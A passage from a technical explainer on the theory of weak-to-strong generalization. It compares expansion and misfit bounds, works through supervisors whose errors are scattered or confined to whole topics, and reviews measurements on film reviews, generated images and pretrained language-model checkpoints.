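| 30 times in overlap images | +15 | 0 |
| 30 times in hard-only images with correct labels | +15 | +8 |
| 30 times in hard-only images with wrong labels | −15 | −22 |
| Net effect on learning the right meaning | +15 | −14 |

The student now starts to unlearn the hard signal. It learned what the signal means from the overlap images, but once it fits those images well, they no longer reinforce what it learned. Oh and colleagues explain this in general terms but leave the proof as an open problem. In their simulations, accuracy often fell to about the supervisor's level or slightly below.

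An experiment with handwritten digits also tested the theory. The digits 4 to 9 were dimmed to 2% of their brightness, which made them the hard signals, and digits were combined into pairs that were both even or both odd. The student's advantage over its supervisor was −1.4 percentage points with 500 pseudolabels, 2.4 with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500 and 0.7 with 2,500. The rise and fall fit the theory, but the students' accuracy varied by one to four points between runs, so the evidence is weak.

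*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) gives a more exact account of the late phase in a different model, where only the last layer of each network learns. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and the student an unlimited number. The paper's formulas give the student's error at every moment of training and closely match simulations. If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly the supervisor's error. If training stops at the right time, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the supervisor's, for example to around 1% of the target's variance when the supervisor's error is 10%. No stopping time can do better than the square. When the target combines simple and complex components, each may need a different stopping time, so the gain can be smaller.

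Early stopping also helps in practice on some tasks, as Burns and colleagues found with ChatGPT's reward-model data. But it is hard to know when to stop without true labels, because the student's agreement with the supervisor keeps rising while its accuracy falls.

### When pretraining supplies the hard pattern

Oh and colleagues' student starts from random weights, so it has to learn the hard signals from the overlap images. A pretrained student may have learned them already, in which case it only needs to learn the easy part from the supervisor's labels, as in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025).

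The paper's example is conversation in an unfamiliar language. It requires vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to the task, and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. In the mathematical version, the correct output is the sum of an easy function of one direction in the input space and a hard function of another. The easy function has a linear trend (for example, z), but the hard function has none (for example, z² − 1), so a single step of gradient descent can't find the hard function's direction.

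The supervisor takes one such step on true labels and learns only the easy direction. The student's initial weights already point partly in the hard direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one step on the supervisor's labels, the student's weights reflect both directions. They warn that too much training on these labels could make the student forget the hard one. Their theorem concerns the directions in the student's weights and doesn't show that the student's predictions are more accurate.

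They do calculate errors for linear models in which pretraining gives the student a direction whose correlation with the true one is ζ. This lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to ζ², so a correlation of 0.7 provides about half the benefit of a perfect one. If the correlation is high enough, the student can outperform even a supervisor trained with the best possible amount of regularization. Otherwise, the student can only compensate for too little regularization in the supervisor's training.

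Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less prior knowledge and analyze many training steps. Their model predicts a reward that is the sum of contributions from several tasks, each of which depends on one direction. The student's pretraining narrows the search for a task's direction to an s-dimensional subspace of the full d-dimensional space, but doesn't identify the direction itself. The supervisor has specialized in one task, and the student learns that task's direction within the subspace from the supervisor's labels. The number of steps needed grows roughly as s<sup>3/2</sup>, regardless of d.

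Features for other tasks survive if they overlap little with the subspace being trained and if those tasks have more neurons, or a smaller weight in the reward, than the trained task. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, neurons for the trained task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction within 10,000 steps, and neurons for the other task kept theirs at about 1. Awano and Suzuki compare this with standard fine-tuning on direct labels for the task, where the trained task's neurons had still not converged after 20 million steps and the other task's neurons had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction.

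The two methods in this comparison differ in their inputs as well as their labels. The weak-to-strong student trains on inputs concentrated in the relevant subspace, while standard fine-tuning uses inputs from all directions, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones. The student performs better overall because it learns the supervisor's speciality and keeps its other abilities. The theorem doesn't show that the student corrects the supervisor on the trained task, where the supervisor's own error limits how accurately the student can learn the direction.

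In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how much pretraining a student needs on a task with a single hard direction. If the student starts from random weights and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, it learns essentially nothing, even from true labels. If pretraining brings it close enough to the right direction, training on the supervisor's labels moves it closer, up to a limit set by the supervisor's bias and the step size. The theorem implies an improvement over the supervisor only if the supervisor is further from the truth than this limit. For three common types of network, the proof guarantees that training helps only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, but in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees.

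Yao and colleagues then trained students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors had about one billion parameters, and the tasks were to predict which answers people found more helpful or less harmful. Students from the earliest checkpoints did not beat their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did better, until the improvement levelled off. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the model's representation explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. Some correlation is expected because the students were also linear classifiers on the same representation, but the result fits the idea that training on labels uses structure the model already learned in pretraining.

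### When no input contains both patterns

The general practitioner from the first example may never see a case in which a chest infection helps to identify a rare skin disease. There are then no overlap inputs linking the diseases the doctor knows to those the doctor doesn't. None of these papers fully analyses this situation, so part of what follows goes beyond them.

Shin and colleagues' theorems don't apply to a supervisor that knows only the easy patterns, because they require correctly labelled overlap inputs. Their experiments with extra easy-only and hard-only inputs also suggest that overlap inputs are needed. Oh and colleagues' proofs exclude this case, but their update rule suggests that correct and wrong labels would cancel out on hard-only images, so the student would be no more likely to learn the right meaning of a hard signal than the wrong one.

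This assumes that the supervisor guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A firm misconception would be worse. If the supervisor mislabelled 60 of the 100 Finnish-only reviews with "surkea", a student without bilingual reviews would fit the labels best by learning that the word is praise. Adding the 20 bilingual reviews wouldn't prevent this, because the word would still have 61 positive labels and 59 negative ones. Shin and colleagues assume that at most half of the hard-only labels are wrong, though their counting argument still works above that rate. But the argument covers only students that have already learned the right meaning, and here training would favour the wrong one.

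Pretraining can also connect the two areas. If a multilingual student treats a review and its translation alike, the English labels may be enough, even though no review contains both languages. Having the supervisor abstain on Finnish reviews would probably help, because wrong labels could overwrite what the student knows. Awano and Suzuki's result on surviving features supports this indirectly, but it concerns separate tasks rather than separate parts of one task.

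Experiments are needed to tell whether a given model has such a connection, and the results are often discouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that models trained on easier data do not generalize consistently to harder data, and that this holds across model families and sizes.

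## What the proofs imply when competence is uneven

The even and uneven supervisors are both wrong on 20% of inputs. The even supervisor's errors are spread over all ten topics, while the uneven supervisor is wrong on every input in topics 9 and 10 and on no others. None of the papers on expansion or misfit works through this comparison, so the figures below are deductions from their theorems. For simple arithmetic, the example uses 1,000 inputs, 100 per topic, all with the same true label.

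### What expansion guarantees

Assume that the student is fully robust and disagrees with 200 pseudolabels, as the true labelling does. In Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues, d and α are then both 0.2 and ρ is 0, so the bound becomes

student error ≤ 0.4 − 0.3c.

The two supervisors now differ only in c, which depends on how many mislabelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours.

The even supervisor labels some inputs correctly and others incorrectly in every topic. If 18 of the 20 mislabelled inputs in each topic are neighbours of every correctly labelled input in that topic, and the other two have no neighbours, then c is about 0.9.

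All of the uneven supervisor's correct labels are in topics 1–8, so its errors have correctly labelled neighbours only if some inputs in topics 9 and 10 resemble inputs in other topics. For the general practitioner, some rare skin diseases may look much like common ones. Suppose half of the 200 mislabelled inputs each have eight correctly labelled neighbours of their own, and the rest have none. Then c is about 0.5. If no inputs in topics 9 and 10 resemble inputs in other topics, c is 0, and only the general bound d + α remains.

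| Supervisor's errors | c | Bound from Theorem 4.1 | Bound from the sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over all topics | 0.9 | 13% | 5.2% |
| Two whole topics, half of their inputs with correctly labelled neighbours | 0.5 | 25% | 22.9% |
| Two whole topics, no correctly labelled neighbours | 0 | 40% | 40% |

Only the first row guarantees an error rate below the supervisor's 20%. The 40% bound in the last row is tight, because a student could copy the supervisor's errors in topics 9 and 10 and also get topics 1 and 2 wrong. That student would disagree with exactly 200 pseudolabels, be perfectly robust (since no topic has neighbours in another) and be wrong on 400 inputs.

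Training would not normally produce that student, because another student fits the labels better. When topics 9 and 10 have no outside neighbours, an exact copy of the uneven supervisor is perfectly robust and matches every label. Its error is 20%, the same as the supervisor's. The assumption of 20% disagreement therefore suits the even supervisor better than the uneven one, because a robust student can't match the even supervisor's labels.

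In the middle row, the best-fitting robust student corrects the 100 mislabelled inputs that have correctly labelled neighbours, because those neighbours outnumber each of them eight to one. It copies the other 100 errors. It therefore disagrees with 10% of the labels and is wrong on 10% of inputs, exactly the error rate the sharper bound gives for d = 0.1.

### Where the remaining errors are

For the even supervisor, the theorem also applies to each topic separately. If the student disagrees with 20% of the labels in every topic, its error is at most 13% in every topic.

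Splitting the inputs by topic doesn't help with the uneven supervisor, because its local error rate is 1 in topics 9 and 10 and the theorem requires a rate below one half. Merging these two topics with three of the good ones lowers the share of wrong labels to 40%, but the bound then applies only to the average error over all five.

Such an average can hide a large difference between topics. In the middle row of the table, the sharper bound allows about 229 errors if the student disagrees with 200 labels. In the worst arrangement, half of these are new errors in topics 1–8 and half are copied errors in topics 9 and 10, so the student is wrong on 14% of inputs in the eight good topics and 57% in the two bad ones.

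Expansion theories therefore predict that the supervisor's errors will persist in clusters, among inputs that the student does not connect to anything the supervisor got right. The supervisor's error rate on a topic is not enough to locate these clusters. Even when every label in a topic is wrong, the student may still recover the correct ones if it treats those inputs like correctly labelled inputs elsewhere. A small group of errors in an otherwise easy topic may persist because the student does not treat any other inputs as similar.

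### What changes if the supervisor abstains

Now suppose that the uneven supervisor gives no labels in topics 9 and 10, so that all 800 remaining labels are correct. Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply, because it requires uncovered inputs to have some wrongly labelled neighbours. The weaker theorem still applies, because it needs only correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues assume throughout that some labels are wrong, but the proof of the weaker theorem doesn't use that assumption. For a fully robust student, this theorem limits the error on uncovered inputs to the larger of q and d/c.

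If the student fits all 800 labels, d is 0 and only q matters. q can't be smaller than the share of uncovered inputs that have no labelled neighbours.

| Inputs in topics 9 and 10 with labelled neighbours | Bound on error in these topics | Bound on error over all topics |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 10% |
| None | 100% | 20% |

The bound rises only slightly if the student disagrees with a few labels on the covered inputs. In the second row, each uncovered input that has labelled neighbours has eight, so a robust student that gets the input wrong also disagrees with eight correct labels. If the student disagrees with 16 of the 800 labels, it can get at most two such inputs wrong, and the bound rises from 50% to 51%.

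After abstention, the bounds of 10% and 20% are only worst cases, whereas a robust student that fits the wrong labels as well as possible actually makes those errors. When the supervisor abstains, nothing in the training data pushes the student towards the wrong answer in the unconnected part of topics 9 and 10. The student may get those inputs right if pretraining has taught it something about them, and even guessing between two labels would be right about half the time.

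Abstaining also helps when inputs the supervisor labels correctly are neighbours of inputs it would mislabel. Suppose the 100 inputs in topic 9 are neighbours of one another and of 30 inputs in topic 8, which have no other neighbours. A robust student gives all 130 the same label. If the supervisor mislabels topic 9, the correct label conflicts with 100 pseudolabels and the wrong one with only 30, so the best-fitting student gets all 130 wrong, including the 30 that the supervisor got right. If the supervisor abstains on topic 9, only the 30 correct labels remain, and the student gets all 130 right. Even one correct label would then be enough, whereas correct labels have to outnumber the wrong ones when both are present.

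The benefit depends on where the supervisor abstains. If the even supervisor abstained on two whole topics, this would remove 160 correct labels along with 40 wrong ones, and its error rate on the other eight topics would still be 20%. The uneven supervisor can abstain somewhat more than it needs to. If it also abstained on topic 7, a robust student could still get that topic right as long as the topic's inputs had labelled neighbours in other topics.

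### What misfit guarantees

The theorem of Charikar and colleagues is about numerical labels, so here the true value is 0 for every input and a wrong label is 1. Both supervisors then have a mean squared error of 0.2. One student can distinguish topics but not inputs within a topic. It fits one constant per topic, and the best fit is the average label in that topic. The functions it can fit form a convex class that contains the true function, so the theorem applies. A second student, for comparison, fits a single constant to all ten topics.

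| Supervisor | Student fits | Student's predictions | Misfit | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | One constant per topic | 0.2 everywhere | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Uneven | One constant per topic | 0 in topics 1–8, 1 in topics 9 and 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Even | One constant overall | 0.2 everywhere | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Uneven | One constant overall | 0.2 everywhere | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The student with one constant per topic removes four fifths of the even supervisor's squared error but none of the uneven supervisor's. The cruder student does better with the uneven supervisor because it cannot treat topics 9 and 10 differently from the rest.

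As with the house prices, this improvement comes with larger errors on the inputs that the supervisor got right. The cruder student's squared error falls from 1 to 0.04 in topics 9 and 10, but rises from 0 to 0.04 in topics 1–8. Rounding each prediction to the nearest label removes the added error, since 0.2 rounds to 0. The error matters if someone uses the prediction as a probability, because the student gives a 20% chance to the wrong label on inputs that the supervisor labelled correctly with full confidence.

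Oliveira and Paquette get the same two numbers from a different model, which splits the target into components. These are patterns over the whole input space, not topics. By their formulas, if the supervisor misses a share s of a component's squared size, the student misses at least s² of it, no matter when training stops. If the supervisor misses 20% of every component, early stopping could therefore bring the student's error as low as 4% of the target's variance. Suppose instead that there are ten equal components, and the supervisor captures nearly all of eight and almost nothing of the other two. Then both its error and that of its best possible student are about 20%, because early stopping can remove hardly any of the error on the two components the supervisor misses.

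### Which distinctions the student can draw

A real student will fall somewhere between these two, treating some topics alike and others separately. Suppose it fits one constant to each group of topics. With the uneven supervisor, the student fits the constant b/m to a group of m topics that includes b of the bad ones, and that group adds b²/(10m) to the student's squared error.

| How the student groups the topics | Squared error | Inputs wrong after rounding |
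|---|---|---|
| Two groups of five, with one bad topic in each | 0.04 | 0% |
| Two groups of five, with both bad topics in one | 0.08 | 0% |
| Topics 8, 9 and 10 together, the rest separate | 0.13 | 30% |
| Topics 9 and 10 apart from all others | 0.20 | 20% |

The student copies more of the supervisor's errors when its groups more closely separate the inputs the supervisor labels correctly from those it mislabels. This is also true for the even supervisor, which mislabels a fifth of each topic. If a student could tell those inputs from the rest, it could fit a separate constant to them and would copy every mistake. Pretrained models seem to distinguish subjects especially easily, so errors that follow subject boundaries are probably more likely to persist in the student than errors that follow some obscure feature of the input.

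Li and Cai's formulas imply that when a student fits a linear class by least squares, adding features to that class can never reduce the part of a given supervisor error that the student transmits. But extra features also let the student represent more of the truth, so a more expressive student may still be better.

This second effect does not appear in the ten-topic example because the true value is the same in every topic. Suppose the true value is 0 in topics 1–5 and 1 in topics 6–10, and the supervisor again reverses topics 9 and 10. The average label is now 0.3. A student with one constant predicts 0.3 for every input, and its squared error is 0.29, worse than the supervisor's 0.20. A student with one constant per topic copies the supervisor exactly, so its error is also 0.20. Using a cruder student therefore does not always reduce the error that comes from a supervisor being wrong on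 some topics.

The supervisor can reduce the student's error by hedging. Suppose that in the original example it reports 0.5 instead of 1 in topics 9 and 10. The squared error then falls from 0.20 to 0.05 for the student with one constant per topic, and from 0.04 to 0.01 for the student with a single constant. Hedging differs from abstaining because squared loss pulls the student towards 0.5 even if it would otherwise have predicted the truth. If the supervisor abstains on both topics, the student with a single constant learns 0 from the other eight and makes no errors. The student with one constant per topic gets no information about topics 9 and 10, and Charikar and colleagues' theorem gives no bound there because it measures fit and error on the same inputs.

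### Why average accuracy misleads

The differences are large enough that a less accurate supervisor can be the better choice. Suppose a second even supervisor mislabels 30% of the inputs in every topic, so it is 70% accurate. The student with one constant per topic predicts 0.3 everywhere, which gives a squared error of 0.09 and no errors after rounding. With the 80% accurate uneven supervisor, the same student has a squared error of 0.20 and is wrong on a fifth of inputs. If a student trained on true labels would make no mistakes, the PGR after rounding is 1 with the 70% accurate supervisor and 0 with the 80% accurate one.

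Expansion theory also gives a smaller bound for the less accurate supervisor. With c = 0.9 and a student that disagrees with 30% of the labels, the sharper bound is 9.8% for that supervisor and 22.9% for the uneven supervisor with half of its errors connected to correct labels.

The supervisor's labels can't show which situation one is in, because the uneven supervisor gives exactly the labels that a perfect supervisor would give if topics 9 and 10 belonged to the other class. This is a simple case of Li and Cai's result that unlabelled data can't show whether a student improves. They also show that comparing several supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share, so adding a second supervisor that mislabels the same topics doesn't help.

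A few true labels would expose an error this large. Ten chosen at random have an 89% chance of including at least one from topic 9 or 10. But someone who knows those topics would have to provide the labels, and in the setting that motivates this research, there may be no such person.

### Where the two families disagree

Both families predict that the student will repeat the uneven supervisor's errors if it treats the two bad topics separately from the rest. They differ on what counts as an improvement. When the student groups topics 8, 9 and 10 together, two thirds of the labels in the group are wrong, and the student predicts 0.67 there. Its squared error over all inputs falls from 0.20 to 0.13, as Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees. But after rounding, the student also gets topic 8 wrong, and its share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 30%. Expansion theories give no guarantee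 for such a group because most of its labels are wrong, which is a more useful conclusion than the fall in squared error for anyone who has to act on the student's answers.

The two families also give different results for students that could copy the supervisor but don't. If a large network can fit all of the even supervisor's scattered errors, its class contains the supervisor, so the closest fit has zero misfit and Charikar and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. Theorem 4.1 applies to the student that training actually produces, so the 13% bound still holds if that student labels similar inputs alike.

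Strictly, a larger class can also weaken the expansion guarantee, because c has to hold for every student in the class. Lang and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by counting only students that their training procedure can produce. So if a student gains capacity while remaining equally consistent, expansion theories predict little change, while misfit theories predict that it will inherit more of the supervisor's errors if it fits the labels as closely as it can.

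A student that is the closest fit to its supervisor within a limited class can drop errors that the class cannot represent, even if no two inputs count as neighbours. An expansion bound then gives no reason to expect the improvement. Neither family of theories includes the other. Misfit theories are more useful when the limits of the student's class stop it from copying the supervisor's errors, and expansion theories are more useful when its consistency between inputs does.

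### Must a very strong student copy its supervisor?

A stronger model can represent more functions, eventually including the supervisor's own function, mistakes and all. That function fits the pseudolabels better than the truth does, so it seems that weak-to-strong generalization must disappear as students improve. This is a theorem in some theoretical models, such as Oliveira and Paquette's when training never stops.

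*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, examines this argument in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner gives each of a set of hypotheses a prior probability, then shifts probability towards those that predict the data best. The post first replies that a strong model may contain all of a weak model's hypotheses and still be unable to imitate it. Suppose the weak model believes that a coin lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. Labels drawn from this model one at a time look like tosses of a fair coin. A stronger model may contain both of these hypotheses but lack the hypothesis "fair coin", and then it can't reproduce the labels. Only a much stronger model is certain to contain "fair coin".

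This reply works for supervisors whose labels are random draws from a mixture of beliefs, but it offers little protection against a fixed blind spot. This is because the uneven supervisor's labels follow one short rule, "correct except in topics 9 and 10", which a student with modest abilities can represent.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, suggests that students also don't copy the supervisor because their prior favours the truth, even though the labels favour the supervisor's heuristics. A rough calculation shows how quickly wrong labels can outweigh such a prior. Suppose a student compares the hypothesis that the labels follow the truth with the hypothesis that they follow the supervisor's flawed rule, and under each allows a 10% chance that any label is a slip. Each label that contradicts the truth then multiplies the odds in favour of the flawed rule by 9. The other labels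 fit both hypotheses equally well, so they don't change the odds.

The uneven supervisor's flawed rule is easy to find because there are only 45 ways to choose two topics out of ten. Suppose the student initially assigns equal probability to the supervisor being right everywhere and to its being wrong on some pair of topics. The odds then start at 45 to 1 in favor of the true rule over any particular flawed one. Each label that contradicts the truth shifts these odds by a factor of 9 toward the flawed rule, so two such labels are enough to reverse them (9 × 9 = 81). Since a fifth of the labels contradict the truth, the student needs about ten labels in total.

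Scattered errors can be much harder to learn. If they follow no pattern that the student can represent, it can only memorize them one by one, which doesn't help it predict errors on new inputs. If the pattern is the full workings of the supervisor, the student has to pick out that one function from a vast number of others. If specifying the function takes a million bits, and each bit halves its prior probability, the student needs about 315,000 contradicted labels, or 1.6 million labels in total, to overcome the prior.

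Neural networks are not exact Bayesian learners, so only the contrast between these numbers matters. The argument about very strong students is correct in the limit, because unlimited contrary evidence overrides any fixed prior. But a student may have to be far stronger before it copies scattered errors, while a student of ordinary strength may already copy errors that fill whole topics. Robustness doesn't delay this copying, since a student can copy the supervisor's errors throughout an isolated topic and still be perfectly consistent.

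Greater strength can also have the opposite effect, because a better student may detect that topics 9 and 10 obey the same principles as the rest. In expansion terms, this gives the mislabelled inputs correctly labelled neighbours and raises c. In Bayesian terms, it raises the prior on the truth. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, so greater size does not always bring the limit closer.

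The LessWrong post proposes to prevent imitation by limiting how much the student can learn from the supervisor. Each label would shift the odds by only a modest factor. This only slows imitation, so the post also caps the combined influence of all the labels. If the cap is a factor of 1,000, a student that starts with odds of a million to one for the truth will still favour it by 1,000 to 1, however many labels it sees. A student that starts with odds of 45 to 1 could still end up with the flawed rule. A tighter cap would protect it but would also restrict what it could learn from the correct labels in topics 1–8. The post leaves open how to measure the total influence. With the uneven supervisor, each topic would need its own cap, loose where the supervisor is competent and tight where it isn't, and setting these caps would require knowing where it is competent.

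All of this assumes that the student already has some reason to favour the truth. According to the post, that reason comes mainly from pretraining, so weak labels can bring out roughly the best of what the pretraining data contains, and can extend to new cases only if the data includes similar ones. The argument is informal, and the post allows that neural network architecture may also supply useful tendencies. If it holds, good dermatology texts in the pretraining data might outweigh the general practitioner's wrong labels, or fill the gap if the doctor abstained. For a disease that no text describes correctly, the student would have to rely on the disease's resemblance to ones the doctor knows.

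## Measurements of expansion and misfit on real data

The comparison of the even and uneven supervisors assumed values for c and the misfit, but on real data both must be measured. Misfit is easy to measure by comparing the student's predictions with the supervisor's labels. Expansion is much harder to measure because it concerns many sets of inputs at once, and their neighbours in the whole population.

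### Estimating expansion from a sample

Checking every subset of the inputs is infeasible, because even a sample of 1,000 inputs has about 10<sup>301</sup> subsets, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding the one that expands least. A sample also contains too few pairs of neighbours to show expansion.

Lang and colleagues reduce the first problem by considering only sets that some available student can produce, since their theorems need expansion only for these. For the second, they use a neighbour generator, a program that takes an input from a set A and returns one of its neighbours in a set B. For a set U within B, the estimate is

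ĉ(U) = (share of the sample from A whose generated neighbour is in U) / (share of the sample from B that is in U).

To study how the student corrects wrong labels, let A contain the mislabelled inputs and B the correctly labelled ones, and let U be the part of B that the student gets right. If the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews and on 72% of the neighbours generated from mislabelled ones, ĉ is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. The method tends to underestimate expansion for any single set, because a mislabelled review may have other neighbours in U that the generator didn't return.

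Theorem 5.1 limits the error that comes from using a sample. Let n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> be the sizes of the two samples and m their sum. Let q̄ be the smallest share of B that any of the sets makes up, and let γ be n<sub>B</sub>q̄/n<sub>A</sub>. Let V be the VC dimension of the family of sets, a standard measure of how flexible the family is. With probability at least 1 − δ, ĉ(U) exceeds the population value by at most

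4(4 + √γ) × √[(V log(2em/V) + log(8/δ)) / (n<sub>A</sub>q̄²)]

for all the sets at once. The error shrinks as the samples grow, so it is possible in principle to check expansion from finite data.

The limit is far too loose to use in practice. Lang and colleagues' student is a linear classifier on 768-dimensional embeddings, which has a VC dimension of 769. If every set makes up at least half of B, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes nearly two billion inputs from each of A and B. The true error is probably much smaller, because theorems of this kind have to hold even for the worst possible distribution.

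Finding the set with the smallest ĉ is also intractable, even within one sample. Lang and colleagues instead train the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the covered training reviews, and keep the smallest ĉ from the five runs. These students share most of their training data, so they probably make similar mistakes. Five runs could easily miss a student that makes different mistakes and whose sets expand much less, in which case the reported c would be too high for the student class as a whole.

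This matters less for the five students themselves, because the proof of Theorem 4.1 uses expansion only for each student's own set. But calculating ĉ requires true labels, and anyone who has those can measure the student's error directly. The method is therefore useful for testing whether the theory's assumptions are realistic, but not for predicting a student's performance without true labels.

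### The film-review test

The data are 50,000 IMDb film reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The supervisor is the two-word rule, which labels only 6% of reviews. If a review contains both "incredible" and "horrible", the rule goes by whichever appears more often, and it abstains if they tie.

A review's neighbours are paraphrases of it. To turn a mislabelled review into a correctly labelled neighbour, one language model first paraphrases it without using either word. GPT-4 then rewrites a sentence to include the word that leads to the correct label. A classifier trained on true labels rejects paraphrases whose sentiment seems to have changed. This classifier appears to use the same embeddings as the student, so the filter may keep more of the neighbours that the student also gets right, which would raise the measured c.

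| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the supervisor (highest of five runs) | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error (highest of five runs) | 4% | 35% |

The bound is below the supervisor's error for negative reviews, where the student corrected most of the wrong labels, and above it for positive reviews, where the worst student was slightly less accurate than the rule. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish cases with correction from cases without it.

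Over the five runs, however, the student's average error on positive reviews was 30.9%, about two points lower than the supervisor's, though the runs varied by more than that (with a standard deviation of 4.6 points). This slight average improvement is consistent with a bound of 37%. On negative reviews, the reported average error is 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a highest error of 4% can't come from the same five runs. The true maximum was probably just above 5%. This hardly changes the result, since the supervisor's error was still about twice as large.

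At these rates of disagreement, the bound guarantees an improvement only if c is above about 0.59 for negative reviews and 0.56 for positive ones. The measured value is well above the threshold for negative reviews but falls short by only 0.06 for positive ones. The test half of the data contains only about 165 mislabelled positive reviews, so chance could shift the estimate for positive reviews by about 0.1.

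The bounds also leave out the term for reviews on which the student isn't robust. By Theorem 4.1, each percentage point of such reviews would add 0.3 points to the bound for negative reviews and 1.9 points to the bound for positive ones. Nobody measured how many there were, so the figures of 5% and 37% are bounds only if the student is robust on every review.

Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the other direction, from mislabelled reviews to correctly labelled ones, which the relaxed theorem of Wei and colleagues requires. For negative reviews it was 0.17, above the theorem's threshold of 0.12. For positive reviews it was 0.32, below the threshold of 0.49, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

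### A small case of uneven competence

The rule's average error on the reviews it labels is about 18%, but the error differs threefold between the two classes. This is probably because people use "horrible" in positive reviews, for example to describe events in the plot, more often than they use "incredible" in negative ones.

Training widened the gap in error between the two classes. On average over five runs, the student's error was less than half the supervisor's on negative reviews but only slightly lower on positive ones, so the ratio of positive-review error to negative-review error rose from about 3 to about 7.

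The student did not simply copy the rule on positive reviews. With two labels, the share of inputs on which the student is wrong and the supervisor right is

(student error + disagreement − supervisor error) / 2.

If the highest error and the highest disagreement come from the same run, the student got 15.5% of positive reviews wrong that the supervisor had labeled correctly. It corrected the supervisor's wrong labels on about 13.5% of positive reviews and copied them on another 19.5%. It therefore fixed about two fifths of the wrong labels but got almost a quarter of the correctly labeled reviews wrong. On negative reviews, the same calculation gives 9.5% corrected and only 2.5% newly wrong.

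Both local error rates are below one half, so this case is much milder than one where the supervisor is wrong on whole topics. The regions are also the true classes, which contain reviews of every sort. Still, the result fits the deductions about uneven competence, because the student gained most where the supervisor was already good and expansion was high.

### Reviews that the rule never labelled

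The rule abstains on 94% of reviews. For these reviews, the preprint gives both expansion values that Theorem 4.2 uses for each class. The fourth row below follows from the weaker theorem, which uses only the first value.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion to correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to wrongly labelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on the student's error | 37% | 33% |
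| Bound without the second kind of expansion | 84% | 58% |
| Student's error (highest of five runs) | 16% | 29% |

Guessing would be wrong half the time, so only the first pair of bounds is informative. But the bound for negative reviews is fragile because it depends on small differences between measured quantities. Lowering 0.16 to 0.14 would roughly double it.

The student's overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of student trained on true labels. The bag-of-words student reached 84.9% when trained on true labels. When trained on the rule's labels, it called every uncovered review negative and reached only 50.1%.

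The rule's unevenness seems to have spread to the reviews it didn't label, where the SentenceBERT student's average error was 14.2% on negative reviews and 25.1% on positive ones. The wrong labels may not be the only cause, since negative reviews also outnumber positive ones among the covered reviews. About 70% of all pseudolabels are negative, which could make the student more likely to predict negative on any review.

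### Expansion among generated images

Wei and colleagues checked their own version of expansion with images from BigGAN, a neural network that generates pictures. Using a generator let them search the whole population for neighbours instead of relying on a sample. They trained a classifier to sort the images into ten broad classes, such as dogs, birds and boats. The classifier mislabelled 6.26% of the images.

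For each of 2,000 other images, they then searched for a similar image that the classifier got wrong. The search started from the numbers BigGAN had used to generate the original and adjusted them step by step to make the classifier's answer worse while keeping the picture close to the original. For 20% of the images, it found a mislabelled neighbour that looked nearly the same, differing by about 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

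The set of mislabelled images therefore has a neighbourhood about 3.2 times its own size. If we subtract the mislabelled images themselves, correctly labelled neighbours make up about 14% of the population and outnumber the errors by about two to one. This supports the assumption behind the relaxed theorem. But it was measured on one set, with one classifier and one choice of distance, while the theorem requires every sufficiently large part of the mislabelled set to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. A cluster of errors with no such neighbours could exist without changing the total much.

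The classifier then acted as supervisor for a new student, which also learned to give consistent answers to slightly altered images. The student's error was 4.31%, almost a third lower than the supervisor's. It correctly labelled 67% of the mislabelled neighbours that the search had found, and was right more often on those closer to the correctly labelled originals. This is direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. However, the search targeted errors next to correct answers, which may be why the student corrected 67% of these errors but reduced overall error by less than a third.

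Wei and colleagues also tested the value of consistency on real images, with supervisors trained on a different kind of image. Four of their six tasks appear here.

| Supervisor learned from | Student tested on | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student's accuracy with consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | House numbers | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits on coloured backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% |
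| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| Photographs (STL-10) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

Consistency training helped in all six tasks, but the gains ranged from 0.3 to 19 points. The largest gain came with a supervisor that was wrong on 43% of inputs, more than Theorem 4.3 allows, so consistency training can help even when the theorem's conditions don't hold. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the team used true labels to decide when to stop training.

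### Misfit in simulations and molecules

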